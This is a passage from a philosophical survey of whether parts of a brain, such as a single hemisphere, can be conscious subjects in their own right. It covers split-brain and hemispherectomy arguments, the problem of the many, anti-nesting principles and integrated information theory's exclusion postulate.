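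Surgery can remove a whole hemisphere, but often after the brain has had years to adapt. The drug acts too quickly for the brain to adapt, but it does not reach the whole hemisphere. Together, these two kinds of evidence make a strong case that one hemisphere is enough for consciousness, provided that it stays connected to the brainstem and other deep structures.

### Puccetti's two minds

The philosopher Roland Puccetti believed that everyone with a normal brain has two minds. Puccetti (1981), in *The case for mental duality*, argued that this idea is neither incoherent nor demonstrably false. His best-known reasoning starts from split-brain patients:

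1. After surgeons separate the hemispheres, the patient has two minds.
2. Cutting nerve fibres cannot create a mind.

So the patient already had two minds before the operation.

If that is true of the patients, it is presumably true of everyone else, since nobody thinks epilepsy gives people an extra mind. Premise 2 is appealing because a surgeon who cuts the corpus callosum adds nothing to the brain. The conclusion could also explain why a mute right hemisphere doesn't seem alarmed to hear the body speak after the operation. It would already be used to hearing speech it didn't produce.

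The disputes about split-brain patients in the previous section all bear on premise 1. Premise 2 is also doubtful, because removing a connection can turn one thing into two. For example, a dam can divide a lake into two lakes, but that doesn't mean there were two lakes before the dam.

Whether minds are like lakes in this respect depends on what makes two minds distinct. Schechter's *The Subject in Neuropsychology* (2015) finds that early split-brain research already used the distinction between direct and indirect interaction. In an intact brain, the hemispheres interact directly through the corpus callosum. If this direct interaction makes them one mind, cutting the corpus callosum could create a second mind. Puccetti would need a further reason to think that two minds can be as closely connected as the hemispheres normally are.

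Daniel Dennett objected that a mind is an abstraction, not something one can count. Puccetti, in *Dennett on the Split-Brain*, answered that some people have survived the removal of the left hemisphere, and that by Dennett's criteria these people would have no minds. If Puccetti is right about what the criteria imply, that is a good reason to reject them. But these cases show only that a right hemisphere can support a mind after the left one is gone, not that it has a mind of its own while both are working.

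### Blackmon's argument from losing a hemisphere

The philosopher James Blackmon tries to close this gap without assuming anything about split-brain patients. He does assume that a physical thing's experiences supervene on its intrinsic physical properties, so two things in exactly the same internal state must have the same experiences, whatever they are attached to. He then argues as follows:

1. There is sometimes something it is like to lose a hemisphere.
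2. This consists of experiencing interaction with the hemisphere and later experiencing the lack of it.
3. The experience of interaction supervenes on the intrinsic properties of something that survives the operation, namely the other hemisphere or a part of it.

So the surviving hemisphere, or a part of it, was conscious before the operation.

Surgeons could have removed either hemisphere, so Blackmon concludes that both are conscious in a healthy brain. He also counts the mind of the whole brain, for a total of at least three minds. He gives a parallel argument for the Wada test, which anesthetizes one hemisphere for only minutes.

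A sceptic could reject premise 1 by saying that losing a hemisphere might be like dying, with no experience afterwards. Blackmon replies that the survivors show every ordinary sign of consciousness, so doubting their experience is much like doubting other people's. He also compares the operation to the ordinary loss of neurons throughout life, during which people stay conscious. We don't need to know what losing a hemisphere is like, only that it is like something.

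Blackmon doesn't intend Premise 2 to require a strange sensation of being joined to half of one's brain, and compares it to losing a wallet, where a person has the wallet and later lacks it but need not notice when it disappears. A person can also have an experience of interacting with a hemisphere without recognising it as one, just as someone can have a headache without knowing what is happening in their brain. Blackmon wouldn't expect people with intact brains to report what one hemisphere's experience is like, because activity from the other hemisphere could drown out or blend with any such report.

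Premise 3 is much harder to defend. Everyone can agree that something was conscious before the operation and something is conscious after it, but Blackmon needs the surviving hemisphere to have been conscious both times. He reasons that the whole brain cannot experience the loss, because a thing that includes a hemisphere doesn't interact with that hemisphere and cannot become detached from it.

But a person can experience the loss of one of their own parts. Someone who loses a leg, for example, can experience having it and later experience lacking it. In the same way, a single person might have experiences that depend on both hemispheres before the operation and on only one afterwards. That person would experience a loss even if the surviving hemisphere had never had experiences of its own while the other hemisphere was working.

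Patients' memories do not settle whether each hemisphere is conscious in an intact brain. In the abstract of a talk, *Independently Conscious Brain Regions* (2016), Blackmon says that people who survive the loss of a hemisphere can remember what it was like to live with both. The remaining hemisphere might remember this because it had the experience itself, or because it kept a record of an experience that belonged to the whole brain. Similarly, if half the members of a committee resign, the others still have the minutes of decisions that only the full committee could make.

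Blackmon distinguishes between really experiencing a loss and merely believing that one has, and applies his argument only to cases of really experiencing one. This protects premise 2 from examples of false memory. However, we cannot then use a survivor's memories to show that the surviving hemisphere really experienced a loss, because the hemisphere would have the same memories if the earlier experience had belonged only to the whole brain.

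The assumption about supervenience does not settle the question either, because the earlier experience could supervene on intrinsic properties of the whole brain. If the surviving hemisphere were in the same internal state before and after the operation, the assumption would imply that it had the same experiences both times. But the operation stops signals from the other hemisphere, which changes the surviving hemisphere's state.

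A defender could repair the argument by imagining a device that sends the surviving hemisphere exactly the signals the other hemisphere used to send. The surviving hemisphere would then be in the same internal state as one in an intact brain. If it were conscious when attached to the device, Blackmon's assumption would imply that it had also been conscious when attached to the other hemisphere. This version doesn't rely on memory or on an experience of loss, but it relies entirely on the disputed claim that consciousness is intrinsic.

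Blackmon also supports premise 3 with an example from the philosopher Paul Churchland, who imagined joining people's brains with a link as rich as the corpus callosum. Blackmon finds it implausible that the brains would lose consciousness as soon as someone linked them, and he thinks linked hemispheres shouldn't lose it either. Anyone who accepts maximality will object that the linked brains might support a single larger mind and no longer have minds of their own.

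### Persons, souls and the brainstem

Blackmon considers three objections to premise 3. The first is that a connected hemisphere is not a person, perhaps because one person cannot be part of another, and so has no experiences. He answers that many animals are probably conscious without being persons. This defeats the objection, because his conclusion is about experience, not personhood.

He adds a dilemma. If a hemisphere can never be associated with a distinct person, then people who have had a hemispherectomy are not persons, which is absurd. If it can be, but only while disconnected, then persons must come into existence and vanish as the drug takes effect and wears off during a Wada test. This second argument is less convincing. The patient could be the same person throughout, relying on both hemispheres at first, then mainly on the left, then mainly on the right, so no one would have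 to come into existence or vanish.

Another objection comes from *interactionist dualism*, the view that the mind is non-physical and that it and the brain affect each other. A dualist could say that one mind used to interact with two hemispheres and now interacts with one. Blackmon replies that this denies his assumption about supervenience, and he claims only that there are many minds if that assumption is true. He also thinks most versions of dualism are testable, because if they were true, scientists should be able to find brain events that no physical cause explains.

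Blackmon then asks what would happen if surgeons completely separated two healthy hemispheres. The single mind might interact with the left, the right, both or neither. In three of these cases, at least one hemisphere would keep working without a mind. He admits that this doesn't refute dualism, but dualists would need to say which option is right and why.

The last objection is that both hemispheres share a brainstem, which survives the operation. Perhaps the mind belongs to the brainstem, and the hemispheres are only elaborate organs that process information for it. Blackmon thinks this conflicts with what we know about the brain, because everything the prefrontal cortex does to plan and restrain behaviour would then be unconscious. The prefrontal cortex's complexity doesn't by itself show that it is conscious, but the objection needs evidence that the hemispheres contribute only information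 to consciousness, and Blackmon finds none.

He does not discuss a more moderate version. Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020), in *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, distinguish two ways in which deep brain structures might make consciousness possible. They might only activate the cortex, as lightning starts a forest fire, in which case something else could activate it instead. Or their activity might be part of what consciousness physically consists in. If so, a hemisphere could not be conscious without them.

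Even so, this would not get rid of the extra minds. Blackmon could say that one mind depends on the left hemisphere and the brainstem, and another on the right hemisphere and the same brainstem. The two systems would overlap, but either could survive the loss of the other's hemisphere.

### From a hemisphere to a single neuron

Blackmon's reasoning also applies to parts of the brain other than hemispheres. People stay conscious after a minor stroke destroys a small patch of brain, or after a single neuron dies. By the same reasoning, the rest of the brain was already conscious in its own right before the loss. In a brain with 86 billion neurons, there are 86 billion ways to leave out one neuron and about 3.7 × 10²¹ ways to leave out two. Blackmon accepts that each brain has many billions of minds, most of them overlapping. The philosopher Peter Unger called this sort of conclusion incredible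 and disturbing.

Blackmon thinks the small cases may be more convincing than the large ones, since no one doubts that a person is still conscious after losing a neuron. This makes premise 1 more secure but premise 3 less plausible, because we would naturally say that one person lost a neuron. Hardly anyone would say that a slightly smaller subject had existed all along and lost a neighbouring neuron. If we can describe the death of a neuron without a second subject, we need a reason not to describe a hemispherectomy in the same way.

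Nagel raised a related worry in a footnote to his 1971 paper on split-brain patients. Surgeons could in principle separate vision, hearing and speech within a single hemisphere. If everyone has two minds because the hemispheres can work separately, then by the same reasoning each hemisphere could contain several cooperating minds with different skills. "Where is one to stop?" Nagel asked. He thought that if the number of minds is largely arbitrary, there is no point in asking how many there are.

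Blackmon answers that the number of minds in a brain may be unknown without being arbitrary. Nobody knows how much brain, or what kind of structure, is enough for a mind, but that was already true when people assumed there was one mind per brain. Although this is a fair reply to the claim that any stopping place must be arbitrary, we still can't say where to stop, and there may be no exact boundary to discover.

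Nagel's cases are not equally well supported. People can talk, remember and hold jobs with one hemisphere, but we have no comparable evidence that a visual area would be conscious if it were separated from the rest of the brain. Someone can therefore accept that both hemispheres are conscious without accepting that a visual area is. It is harder to deny that the brain minus any one neuron is conscious, because it clearly would be if that neuron died. Someone who thinks each hemisphere is conscious only because it could survive alone has the same reason to think each of these nearly complete brains is conscious.

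### Hemispheres left alive in the skull

After a hemispherotomy, the disconnected hemisphere can no longer control the body and receives almost no information from outside, though in some patients it keeps a connection that carries smells. Bayne and colleagues use the term *island of awareness* for a stream of consciousness that sensory input does not shape and that cannot affect behaviour, and they suggest that a disconnected hemisphere might have one. If it did, it would be unclear whether the experiences belonged to a second subject or to a patient with two separate streams of experience.

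Nobody can question a disconnected hemisphere, so researchers have looked at its activity. For *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020) scanned two children after surgery. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results. The disconnected hemispheres had less blood flow than normal, but their areas were still active together in organised networks. A computer classifier rated the pattern as similar to that of patients in a minimally conscious state, who show slight or intermittent signs of awareness.

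Bauer and colleagues studied the *default-mode network*, a set of areas that becomes more active when people daydream, remember or think about themselves. They could analyse it in the disconnected hemispheres of eight patients whose brain damage had largely spared it. Activity in its areas still rose and fell together, much as in healthy people. However, the usual tendency for other areas to become less active as this network becomes more active, and vice versa, was weaker.

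Bauer and colleagues regard the network's activity as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. Colombo and colleagues point out that the network can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences, which is a reason to doubt that its activity is even necessary. They also note that the network can persist in deep sleep, anaesthesia and coma. Scans of this kind track blood flow, which reflects the activity of neurons only indirectly.

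### Slow waves in awake patients

Colombo and colleagues instead measured electrical activity with 19 scalp electrodes. They searched a Milan hospital's records for children recorded while awake both before and after surgery, and found ten suitable patients. Surgeons had disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of them and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings took place between about seven months and three years after the operation. For each recording, the researchers analysed at least three minutes of quiet wakefulness without signs of epileptic activity.

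They measured the strength of slow waves (0.5 to 2 cycles per second), which are typical of deep sleep, and the *spectral exponent*, which describes how steeply the signal weakens from slow frequencies to fast ones. A steeper fall usually goes with a lower level of consciousness. Earlier studies had found that the spectral exponent tracks consciousness during sleep, under anaesthesia and after brain injury, even in people who are dreaming under ketamine and cannot respond.

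After surgery, slow waves became stronger over the disconnected cortex and the signal fell off more steeply in all ten patients. The other hemisphere showed no significant change in either measure. The researchers also compared the patients with 44 healthy children who had fallen asleep during a recording. The connected hemisphere resembled a waking brain, while the disconnected cortex fell between N2 and N3, the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep.

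The connected hemisphere had also lost its links to the other side, yet it stayed awake. So Colombo and colleagues think the slow waves appear mainly because the disconnected cortex no longer gets input from the thalamus and brainstem, which normally keep the cortex active. Slow waves also appear in slabs of animal cortex that experimenters have cut off from the rest of the brain, so cortex may produce them by default.

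The disconnected cortex wasn't simply asleep, though. Its slow waves were weaker and longer than those of sleeping children, and it lacked *spindles*, the short bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces during sleep. It had also been diseased before the operation, and its activity was already somewhat slower than normal then.

Slow waves are plausibly connected with a lack of experience. Recordings from inside the brain show that cortical neurons repeatedly fall silent together during these waves. This interrupts the complex back-and-forth signalling that is necessary for consciousness according to several theories. The waves after hemispherotomy also resemble the small, local waves that tend to occur in sleepers who, when woken, say they were experiencing nothing. Colombo and colleagues provisionally conclude that awareness in the disconnected cortex is probably absent or reduced.

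The evidence does not justify a firmer conclusion. In a large survey, people woken from the deepest stage of sleep said they had experienced nothing in about 70 per cent of cases, but reported some experience in a substantial minority. People with Angelman syndrome, a rare genetic condition, have strong slow waves while they are awake and conscious. Scalp electrodes can also miss small areas of the brain with wake-like activity.

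These measures ultimately depend on reports, as the eye-movement tests of perception do. If a sleeper had experiences but formed no memory of them, researchers would count the sleeper as unconscious. The measures are still our best guide to whether a hemisphere is conscious when the person could once report experiences normally, but they may be less reliable for a piece of cortex that has been cut off from everything else for years.

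The recordings also don't show whether a hemisphere could ever be conscious on its own. If the brainstem and thalamus merely keep the cortex active, stimulating the disconnected hemisphere in some other way might restore consciousness. If their activity is itself part of consciousness, no such stimulation would work. We would expect slow waves in either case.

For the same reason, the results are only weak evidence against conscious hemispheres in an intact brain, where both hemispheres receive input from the brain regions below them. The slow waves are also a change inside the hemisphere, so someone who thinks consciousness is intrinsic can accept that disconnection ended the hemisphere's consciousness. The results do show that "isolated" has two meanings here. A hemisphere disconnected only from the other hemisphere can support a talking, working person, while one that has lost all its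 connections probably feels little or nothing.

Bayne and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which is to stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse and measure how complex the resulting activity is. This method has detected consciousness in people who were dreaming or could not respond, but the stimulation might trigger seizures in a hemisphere prone to epilepsy. A reply, *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?* (2020), questions whether such a measure captures subjective experience at all. A highly complex response would still be surprising in a hemisphere dominated by slow waves, and would be a good reason to take the possibility of an island of awareness more seriously.

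## Whether joining a larger mind ends a part's own consciousness

The argument that parts of an intact brain are conscious has two premises. The first is that some parts would be conscious if they worked in isolation, and people who remain conscious after losing a hemisphere are good evidence for it. The second is that whatever would be conscious in isolation is also conscious as part of something larger. Without the second premise, the first implies nothing about an intact brain. Nobody can test the second premise by questioning a hemisphere while it is joined to the other one, so the debate is mostly about what kind of property consciousness is and how many subjects it is reasonable to believe in.

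### The argument from intrinsic properties

The main case for premise 2 goes like this:

1. Whether a thing is conscious depends only on its intrinsic physical properties.
2. A part of a brain can have the same intrinsic physical properties when it is attached to the rest as when it works alone.

So a part that would be conscious alone, in a given internal state, is also conscious when it is attached and in that state.

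Blackmon's argument that both hemispheres are conscious relies on the first step. He points out that many theories of mind include it. The step is trivially true if mental properties simply are physical properties, and many people who reject that identity also accept the step. Its opponents include interactionist dualists and *externalists*, who think that what an experience is like depends partly on a creature's history or surroundings.

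The first step is intuitive because changes in our surroundings seem to affect our consciousness only by affecting our brains. *Is Consciousness Intrinsic?* (Mørch, 2019) gives the example of poisonous gas, which makes people unconscious by damaging the brain. If a miracle kept the gas from affecting the brain, they would stay conscious.

In *Against the Doctrine of Microphysical Supervenience*, Merricks (1998) tests whether a property is intrinsic by asking whether a thing could have it if nothing else existed. Being conscious seems to pass this test, unlike being three feet from a dog, which requires a dog to exist too. In *Maximality and Microphysical Supervenience*, Sider (2003) replies that some properties pass the test without being intrinsic. For example, a rock could exist alone, but a rock-shaped portion of the inside of a boulder is not a rock, because of what surrounds it.

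### How often the condition holds

How plausible the second step is depends on the part. For a hemisphere, the difficulty, as the previous section noted, is that removing the other hemisphere stops its signals and so changes the internal state of the one that survives.

*Integrated Information Theory, Intrinsicality, and Overlapping Conscious Systems* (Blackmon, 2021) avoids this problem by imagining devices that supply the missing signals. Suppose S is part of a larger system, such as a region of someone's brain, and S\* is an exact physical duplicate of S that gets the same signals from simple devices following a fixed schedule. If consciousness depends only on intrinsic physical properties, then either S and S\* are both conscious or neither is.

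This version of the argument requires a different premise 1. A hemisphere must be conscious when it is alone but going through the same activity as in an intact brain, not just able to be conscious after the other one is gone. Surgery and the Wada test do not show this directly. It would be surprising if a hemisphere could be conscious without the other's signals but not with them. Still, a hemisphere might do only half of some task in an intact brain and take over the whole task when it is alone, and perhaps experience requires the whole task.

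The condition is easier to meet when the part is nearly the whole. Merricks imagines a person losing a finger, and considers the objection that this changes the rest of the body because blood starts to clot. He replies that we can instead imagine a single atom in the finger vanishing, and that at the first instant afterwards the other atoms have not yet reacted.

Similarly, if a neuron is not going to fire in the next second, it will send its neighbours no spikes in that time, so the rest of the brain will do almost exactly the same things whether or not the neuron is there. The argument from intrinsic properties is therefore more secure for a brain minus one neuron than for a hemisphere, though its conclusion is also much stranger.

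### The problem of the many

Unger begins *The Mental Problems of the Many* with a cloud. Its droplets thin out gradually towards the edge, so nothing settles exactly which droplets belong to it. Two collections of droplets could be identical except that one includes a particular droplet on the far left and the other instead includes one on the far right. They contain the same number of droplets and can have the same mass and volume, so if either is a cloud, both are.

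There are many such pairs of droplets. With only 30 pairs, there are 2³⁰ ways to include one droplet from each, so more than a billion collections are equally good candidates for being the cloud. The same reasoning applies to a brain, whose edges are also unclear at the scale of atoms. Where we normally count one brain, there may be billions that overlap almost completely. If having a brain of this kind is enough for having experiences, there may also be billions of subjects.

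Unger isn't troubled by having billions of overlapping digestive systems, because it seems to be mostly a choice of words whether we say that one of them is digesting a piece of chocolate or that they all are. But he finds it incredible that billions of subjects are tasting the chocolate, each under the illusion that it is the only one in the chair. He thinks this counts in favour of dualism, because a single non-physical self could interact with all the overlapping brains.

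The problem also affects scientific theories of consciousness. Mørch, following the philosopher Jonathan Simon, points out that a global workspace would usually still be a global workspace if it lost a neuron. If being a global workspace is enough for consciousness, a brain contains a huge number of conscious workspaces that differ by a few neurons. Mørch (2025) makes the same point about recurrent processing theory in *Why Consciousness Can’t Overlap*. Such theories can avoid this result by adding a rule that only the largest workspace or process is conscious, but at present they don't have one.

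### Sider and Merricks on a missing finger

Sider presents Merricks's puzzle as follows. Mary has lost her right index finger. Martha is exactly like Mary, except that she still has hers. "Martha-minus" is all of Martha except that finger. Martha-minus matches Mary atom for atom, and Mary is conscious. But Sider and Merricks both think there is only one conscious being where Martha is, so they agree that Martha-minus is not conscious. Each has to explain how Mary can be conscious when Martha-minus is not.

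Merricks accepts that consciousness is intrinsic. He concludes that the atoms in a body and their arrangement do not determine whether those atoms make up something conscious. Either Martha-minus exists and lacks an intrinsic property that Mary has, or Martha's atoms other than those in the finger do not make up an object. He can therefore reject premise 2 without denying that consciousness is intrinsic, which is why the first step of the argument above has to mention intrinsic *physical* properties.

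Sider thinks the success of physics is a strong reason to believe that atoms do settle such matters, so he denies that consciousness is intrinsic. He compares being conscious to being a house. All of a house except one window is not a second house, although it would have been a house if the window had never existed. He thinks "conscious" likewise applies only to something that is not part of a larger conscious thing.

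Sider supports this by asking what evidence we have that Martha-minus is not conscious. She has a working brain, and she "talks" and "laughs" whenever Martha does. She is conscious by our ordinary tests, so he thinks only the rules for using the concept of consciousness can exclude her. He also imagines a universe containing only an exact twin of Martha-minus. The twin would presumably be conscious. Since the twin has the same intrinsic properties as Martha-minus, who is not conscious, consciousness cannot be intrinsic.

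This seems to imply that a single atom in a finger could determine whether something has a rich mental life or none at all. To avoid this, Sider introduces a property he calls *consciousness\**, which a thing has if it meets every requirement for consciousness except the condition about larger things. Martha-minus is conscious\* whether or not a finger is attached to her.

Merricks (*Maximality and Consciousness*, 2003) replies that Sider has accepted many experiencers and merely given them a different name. Being conscious\* feels no different from being conscious, so nobody could tell by introspection which of the two they were. Merricks also denies that consciousness fails to be intrinsic, as Sider concludes, just because the large parts of a conscious thing are not conscious. The large parts of a 60-kilogram object do not weigh 60 kilograms either, but an object's mass is still intrinsic.

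Merricks is right that Sider's solution is largely verbal. On Sider's view, premise 2 is false because Martha-minus would be conscious alone but is not conscious as a part of Martha. But attaching the finger only makes "conscious" the wrong word for Martha-minus, without ending anything she feels. A rule about how we use the word therefore cannot show that a part of a brain feels nothing.

It is also unclear whether Sider's rule covers hemispheres. Merricks interprets it as ruling out consciousness only in parts that have the same thoughts as the larger thing. On this reading, the rule would still allow billions of conscious beings to make up a larger one, as cells make up a body. It would also allow a hemisphere to be conscious if its thoughts differed from the person's.

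### Whether a crowd of thinkers is harmless

Sider thinks the many conscious\* beings are harmless. They share one brain and almost all their other parts, and they think the same thoughts, so they do not compete for space or control. We ignore the extra ones because it is convenient to count just one person. *No Such Thing as Too Many Minds* (2024) goes further and defends the existence of many conscious subjects. It considers metaphysical, phenomenological and moral arguments for tolerating overlapping objects but not overlapping subjects, and concludes that they all fail.

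Merricks uses moral examples to argue that it matters whether many conscious beings are sitting in his chair. If they are, some of them have his hair as an essential part and will not survive a haircut, so going to the barber would be "tantamount to contemplating murder". One could reply that the haircut interrupts no one's train of thought, because countless nearly identical beings go on having the same experiences. This reply is more convincing if the overlapping beings share a single experience than if each has a separate one.

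Unger's sense that he is alone in his chair is weak evidence that he is the only subject there. If there were billions of nearly identical subjects, each would have the same sense of being alone, so we would expect it whether or not the others existed. Simplicity is a better reason to reject the other subjects. But people who accept them are only saying that more of the overlapping things already there are conscious, which adds no new material to the world.

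If the crowd is harmless, the problem of the many is a much weaker objection to premise 2. But other extra subjects may not be harmless. Sider doesn't worry about the crowd because its members overlap almost completely. A hemisphere, however, is only about half of a person's brain. If it is conscious, it could miss much of what the person experiences, which would make it differ from the person more than the members of the crowd differ from one another.

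### Rules against nesting

Hilary Putnam included an early anti-nesting principle in the version of functionalism he proposed in 1967. Under this principle, nothing that can feel pain divides into parts that each have the kind of functional organisation needed to feel pain. He wanted to avoid the conclusion that a swarm of bees is a single thing that feels pain.

Block's 1978 paper *Troubles with Functionalism* contains two examples that bear on such rules. In the first, a billion people in China each do the work of one neuron, using two-way radios, and together they control an artificial body for an hour. If functionalism is true, this network has a mind like yours. Block found that absurd and took it as an objection to functionalism. Putnam could reply that, under his clause, the network feels no pain because its members can feel pain themselves.

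Block's second example suggests that this clause excludes too much. In it, beings much smaller than an electron build spaceships and fly them so that the ships behave exactly like elementary particles. You move to a place where all matter is made of these ships, and as you eat and breathe, they gradually replace the particles in your body. You would go on talking and behaving as before, and it is hard to believe that you would stop feeling pain because your body now contained these beings.

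In both examples, the doubt is about whether the whole is conscious, not whether its parts stay conscious. Tomasik (2015), in *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation*, points out that the people of China would not become unconscious by operating their radios. This supports premise 2 in a case where we could ask the parts whether they were conscious. It only modestly supports the view that hemispheres are conscious, because a radio operator exchanges a few simple signals with other people, while the two hemispheres are in constant and much richer contact. Tomasik also notes that the network raises a problem of the many, since China minus one unimportant citizen might be another collective mind.

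An anti-nesting principle counts against premise 2 only if it rules out consciousness in the parts rather than in the whole. Putnam's clause rules it out in the whole. If each hemisphere of an intact brain had the organisation needed to feel pain, the clause would imply that the person felt none. Putnam could avoid this by denying that joined hemispheres have that organisation, but then the denial, not the clause, would count against premise 2.

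Schwitzgebel argued in 2015 that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Its citizens exchange a great deal of information, and the country as a whole monitors its borders, responds to threats and makes statements about itself. He thinks materialists would count an oddly built alien as conscious if it did things this sophisticated, so they need a good reason to treat the United States differently. An anti-nesting principle would provide one, but according to Mørch, he objects that integrated information theory's version seems to be stipulated without argument or evidence.

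François Kammerer replied that such a principle need not be arbitrary. Roughly, he proposed that a group is not conscious if it has the right organisation only because its members have thoughts about the group. This could exclude the United States, whose institutions work partly because voters and officials think about the country. It need not exclude the person made of spaceships, since the crews could imitate particles without thinking about a person. But Kammerer's principle denies consciousness to the whole rather than to its parts, so it gives no reason to think that a hemisphere loses consciousness by joining another.

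Knobe and Prinz found in a 2008 study, cited by Mørch, that people strongly resist attributing experiences to groups, even if they will attribute them to other systems very unlike humans. Blackmon suggests that people may resist Block's example partly because of an intuition that either a whole or its parts can have minds, but not both. We already know that the members of a nation are conscious, so this intuition counts against the nation being conscious. In the case of a brain, we start with the knowledge that the person is conscious, so the same intuition counts against the hemispheres. Neither case provides an independent reason to trust it.

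### Integrated information and exclusion

Integrated information theory includes a rule that can actually end a part's consciousness. The theory uses a measure called *integrated information*, or Φ (phi). Roughly, one calculates it like this:

1. Take a system in its present state and work out how far that state narrows down the system's possible past and future states.
2. Imagine dividing the system in two, so that the halves no longer affect each other, and work out how far the past and future are narrowed down now.
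3. Repeat this for different ways of dividing the system, and find the division that makes the least difference.

Φ is the difference that this division makes. If a system consists of two unconnected computers, separating them changes nothing, so its Φ is zero. A system has high Φ if even the least damaging division would greatly reduce its influence on itself.

Almost anything whose parts interact has some Φ. If any amount were enough for consciousness, there would be conscious atoms, neurons, brain regions and societies, many of them inside one another. The theory rules this out with its *exclusion postulate*, under which only the system with the most Φ in any set of overlapping systems is conscious. This maximum is local, because a system is compared only with systems that share some of its parts. Two people in the same room can both be conscious because their brains don't overlap, but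 a person's brain can't be conscious at the same time as one of its hemispheres or the pair of people as a whole.

The following table shows what happens as a surgeon gradually weakens the link between two hemispheres. The values are invented because nobody can calculate Φ for a real brain. The example assumes that no other overlapping system has more Φ, and that weakening the link doesn't change either hemisphere's own Φ.

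| Link between the hemispheres | Φ of the pair | Φ of the left | Φ of the right | What is conscious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30 | 10 | 10 | The pair: one subject |
| Mostly cut | 12 | 10 | 10 | The pair: one subject |
| A few more fibres cut | 10.1 | 10 | 10 | The pair: one subject |
| One more fibre cut | 9.9 | 10 | 10 | Each hemisphere: two subjects |
| Completely cut | 0 | 10 | 10 | Each hemisphere: two subjects |

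Between the third and fourth rows, one subject disappears and two appear. If the surgeon could repair the last fibre, the two would disappear and the single subject would return. Premise 2 is false on this theory, because a hemisphere with a Φ of 10 is conscious alone but not when it belongs to a pair with a Φ of 10.1.

### Minds that depend on a comparison

*Mind is uncountable*, a forum post, objects that on this theory an infinitesimal physical change can cause a drastic mental one. The pair's Φ falls by only 0.2 between those two rows, less than between the first two, where the number of subjects stays the same. The hemispheres' internal activity also need not change when they become conscious.

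Mørch describes a more extreme case. On this theory, connecting many similar elements in a suitable grid can raise the grid's Φ without limit. Suppose engineers connect ten human brains this way. The grid has much less Φ than each brain, so the ten people stay conscious. The engineers keep adding brains until, perhaps at the trillionth, the grid has more Φ than any single brain. At that moment everyone in the grid loses their own consciousness, including people so far from the new connection that it doesn't affect their brains.

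Giulio Tononi, who first developed the theory, told Mørch that random noise in the connections would eventually stop a real grid's Φ from growing. She replies that a grid without noise seems possible in principle, and that noise might not prevent the same thing from happening to simpler conscious elements with less Φ than a brain.

Mørch also defends this kind of dependence against the charge that it involves action at a distance. When a very tall person walks into a large room, someone at the far end instantly stops being the tallest person there, although nothing has happened to them. Being the most integrated system could work the same way. The example shows that such dependence is coherent, but not that consciousness depends on comparisons of this kind. Losing consciousness is supposed to end everything a person feels, whereas someone who stops being the tallest person in a room may not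 notice any difference.

Blackmon also points out that, on this theory, if S belongs to a system with more Φ and S\* does not, then S\* is conscious and S is not, even though the two are physically identical and receive the same signals. S would be what philosophers call a *zombie*, something that has no experience but is physically identical to something conscious. Philosophers usually discuss zombies as merely conceivable, but the theory implies that real ones probably exist inside larger conscious systems.

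He adds that the theory would let people learn surprising things by introspection. Anyone who knows that they are conscious and that the theory is true can infer that no larger system containing them has more Φ than they do. S would follow the same steps and reach a false conclusion.

Supporters of the theory give two main reasons for exclusion. The first is that experience, in their view, has definite borders. But even if mine does, a smaller system inside my brain could have its own experience with definite borders. The second reason is simplicity. Tononi argues that we should accept one cause-effect structure instead of many overlapping ones that "would make no further difference". Blackmon answers that exclusion reduces the number of conscious things but complicates the theory in other ways. With exclusion, one system can be conscious while a physically identical one is not, and whether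 a system is conscious depends on everything that contains it.

Neither reason removes the jump in the table, and some supporters accept it, as Koch does when he applies the theory to split-brain patients. They can fairly say that if the number of subjects is always a whole number, it has to change suddenly at some point. That answers the objection that the change is abrupt, but not that it can happen to a hemisphere whose own activity stays the same.

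The theory also needs a rule for overlapping systems that tie for the most Φ. According to Mørch, the latest version requires a unique maximum, so in a tie the system with the next highest amount is conscious instead. In the example, if the pair's Φ were exactly 10, it seems that some smaller part of the brain would be conscious, rather than the pair or either hemisphere. Exact ties may be very rare, but it is hard to see why a tie should have this effect.

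Blackmon recommends dropping exclusion and accepting that conscious systems overlap, so that both S and S\* could be conscious. But this would not make consciousness completely intrinsic, because Φ depends partly on conditions outside the system. Calculating Φ requires holding those conditions fixed, and fixing them differently can give the same system a different Φ. Supporters say that experience "exists intrinsically", which Mørch interprets as meaning that a conscious system exists for itself and affects itself, not that it is independent of its surroundings.

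### What each view has to give up

Mørch argues that almost every theory of consciousness is incompatible with at least one of three claims: that consciousness is intrinsic, that conscious systems never overlap, and that consciousness consists of more basic properties, such as physical ones. All three could be true if only the smallest global workspace in a brain were conscious. But a child's consciousness presumably grows richer as the brain develops, whereas the smallest workspace could stay the same while larger ones formed around it.

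People who accept premise 2 usually give up the claim that conscious systems never overlap, as Blackmon does openly. This implies that every brain contains a vast number of subjects, most of them almost identical. Someone who wants to accept conscious hemispheres but not all these other subjects needs a further principle to justify the distinction, and the argument from intrinsic properties does not provide one.

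Sider and integrated information theorists reject premise 2 by denying that consciousness is intrinsic. Sider must then accept that an attached part can have everything that matters about consciousness without counting as conscious. For integrated information theorists, the part really feels nothing, but they must accept that two physically identical systems can differ completely in what they feel.

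A functionalist can also reject the premise without any rule about larger minds. Causal roles depend partly on connections, so a hemisphere may play one role when joined to the other and a different role when alone. The functionalist then has to say which differences in role matter, to explain why a hemisphere loses its consciousness when it joins another hemisphere but a citizen stays conscious when they join the radio network.

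The remaining option is to deny that consciousness consists of more basic properties. Merricks can then say that Martha-minus lacks consciousness even though she matches Mary atom for atom, but he must accept that physics cannot explain why. Unger's dualism allows one self per person however many brains overlap in the chair. Its main difficulty is that physical events seem to have sufficient physical causes, which leaves a non-physical mind no role in causing them.

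Mørch prefers a *fusion view*, at least for integrated information theory. On this view, all matter has a simple form of experience or some precursor of it, and when parts combine in the right way, their experiences blend into one and cease to exist separately. Joining a larger mind would then end a part's own consciousness. The view requires fundamental laws of fusion, and there is no sign of such laws in physics. Blackmon objects that even these laws would not make consciousness intrinsic in his sense, because S and S\* would still be physical duplicates, and only S\* would be conscious.

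## Cortical areas and small circuits as conscious subjects

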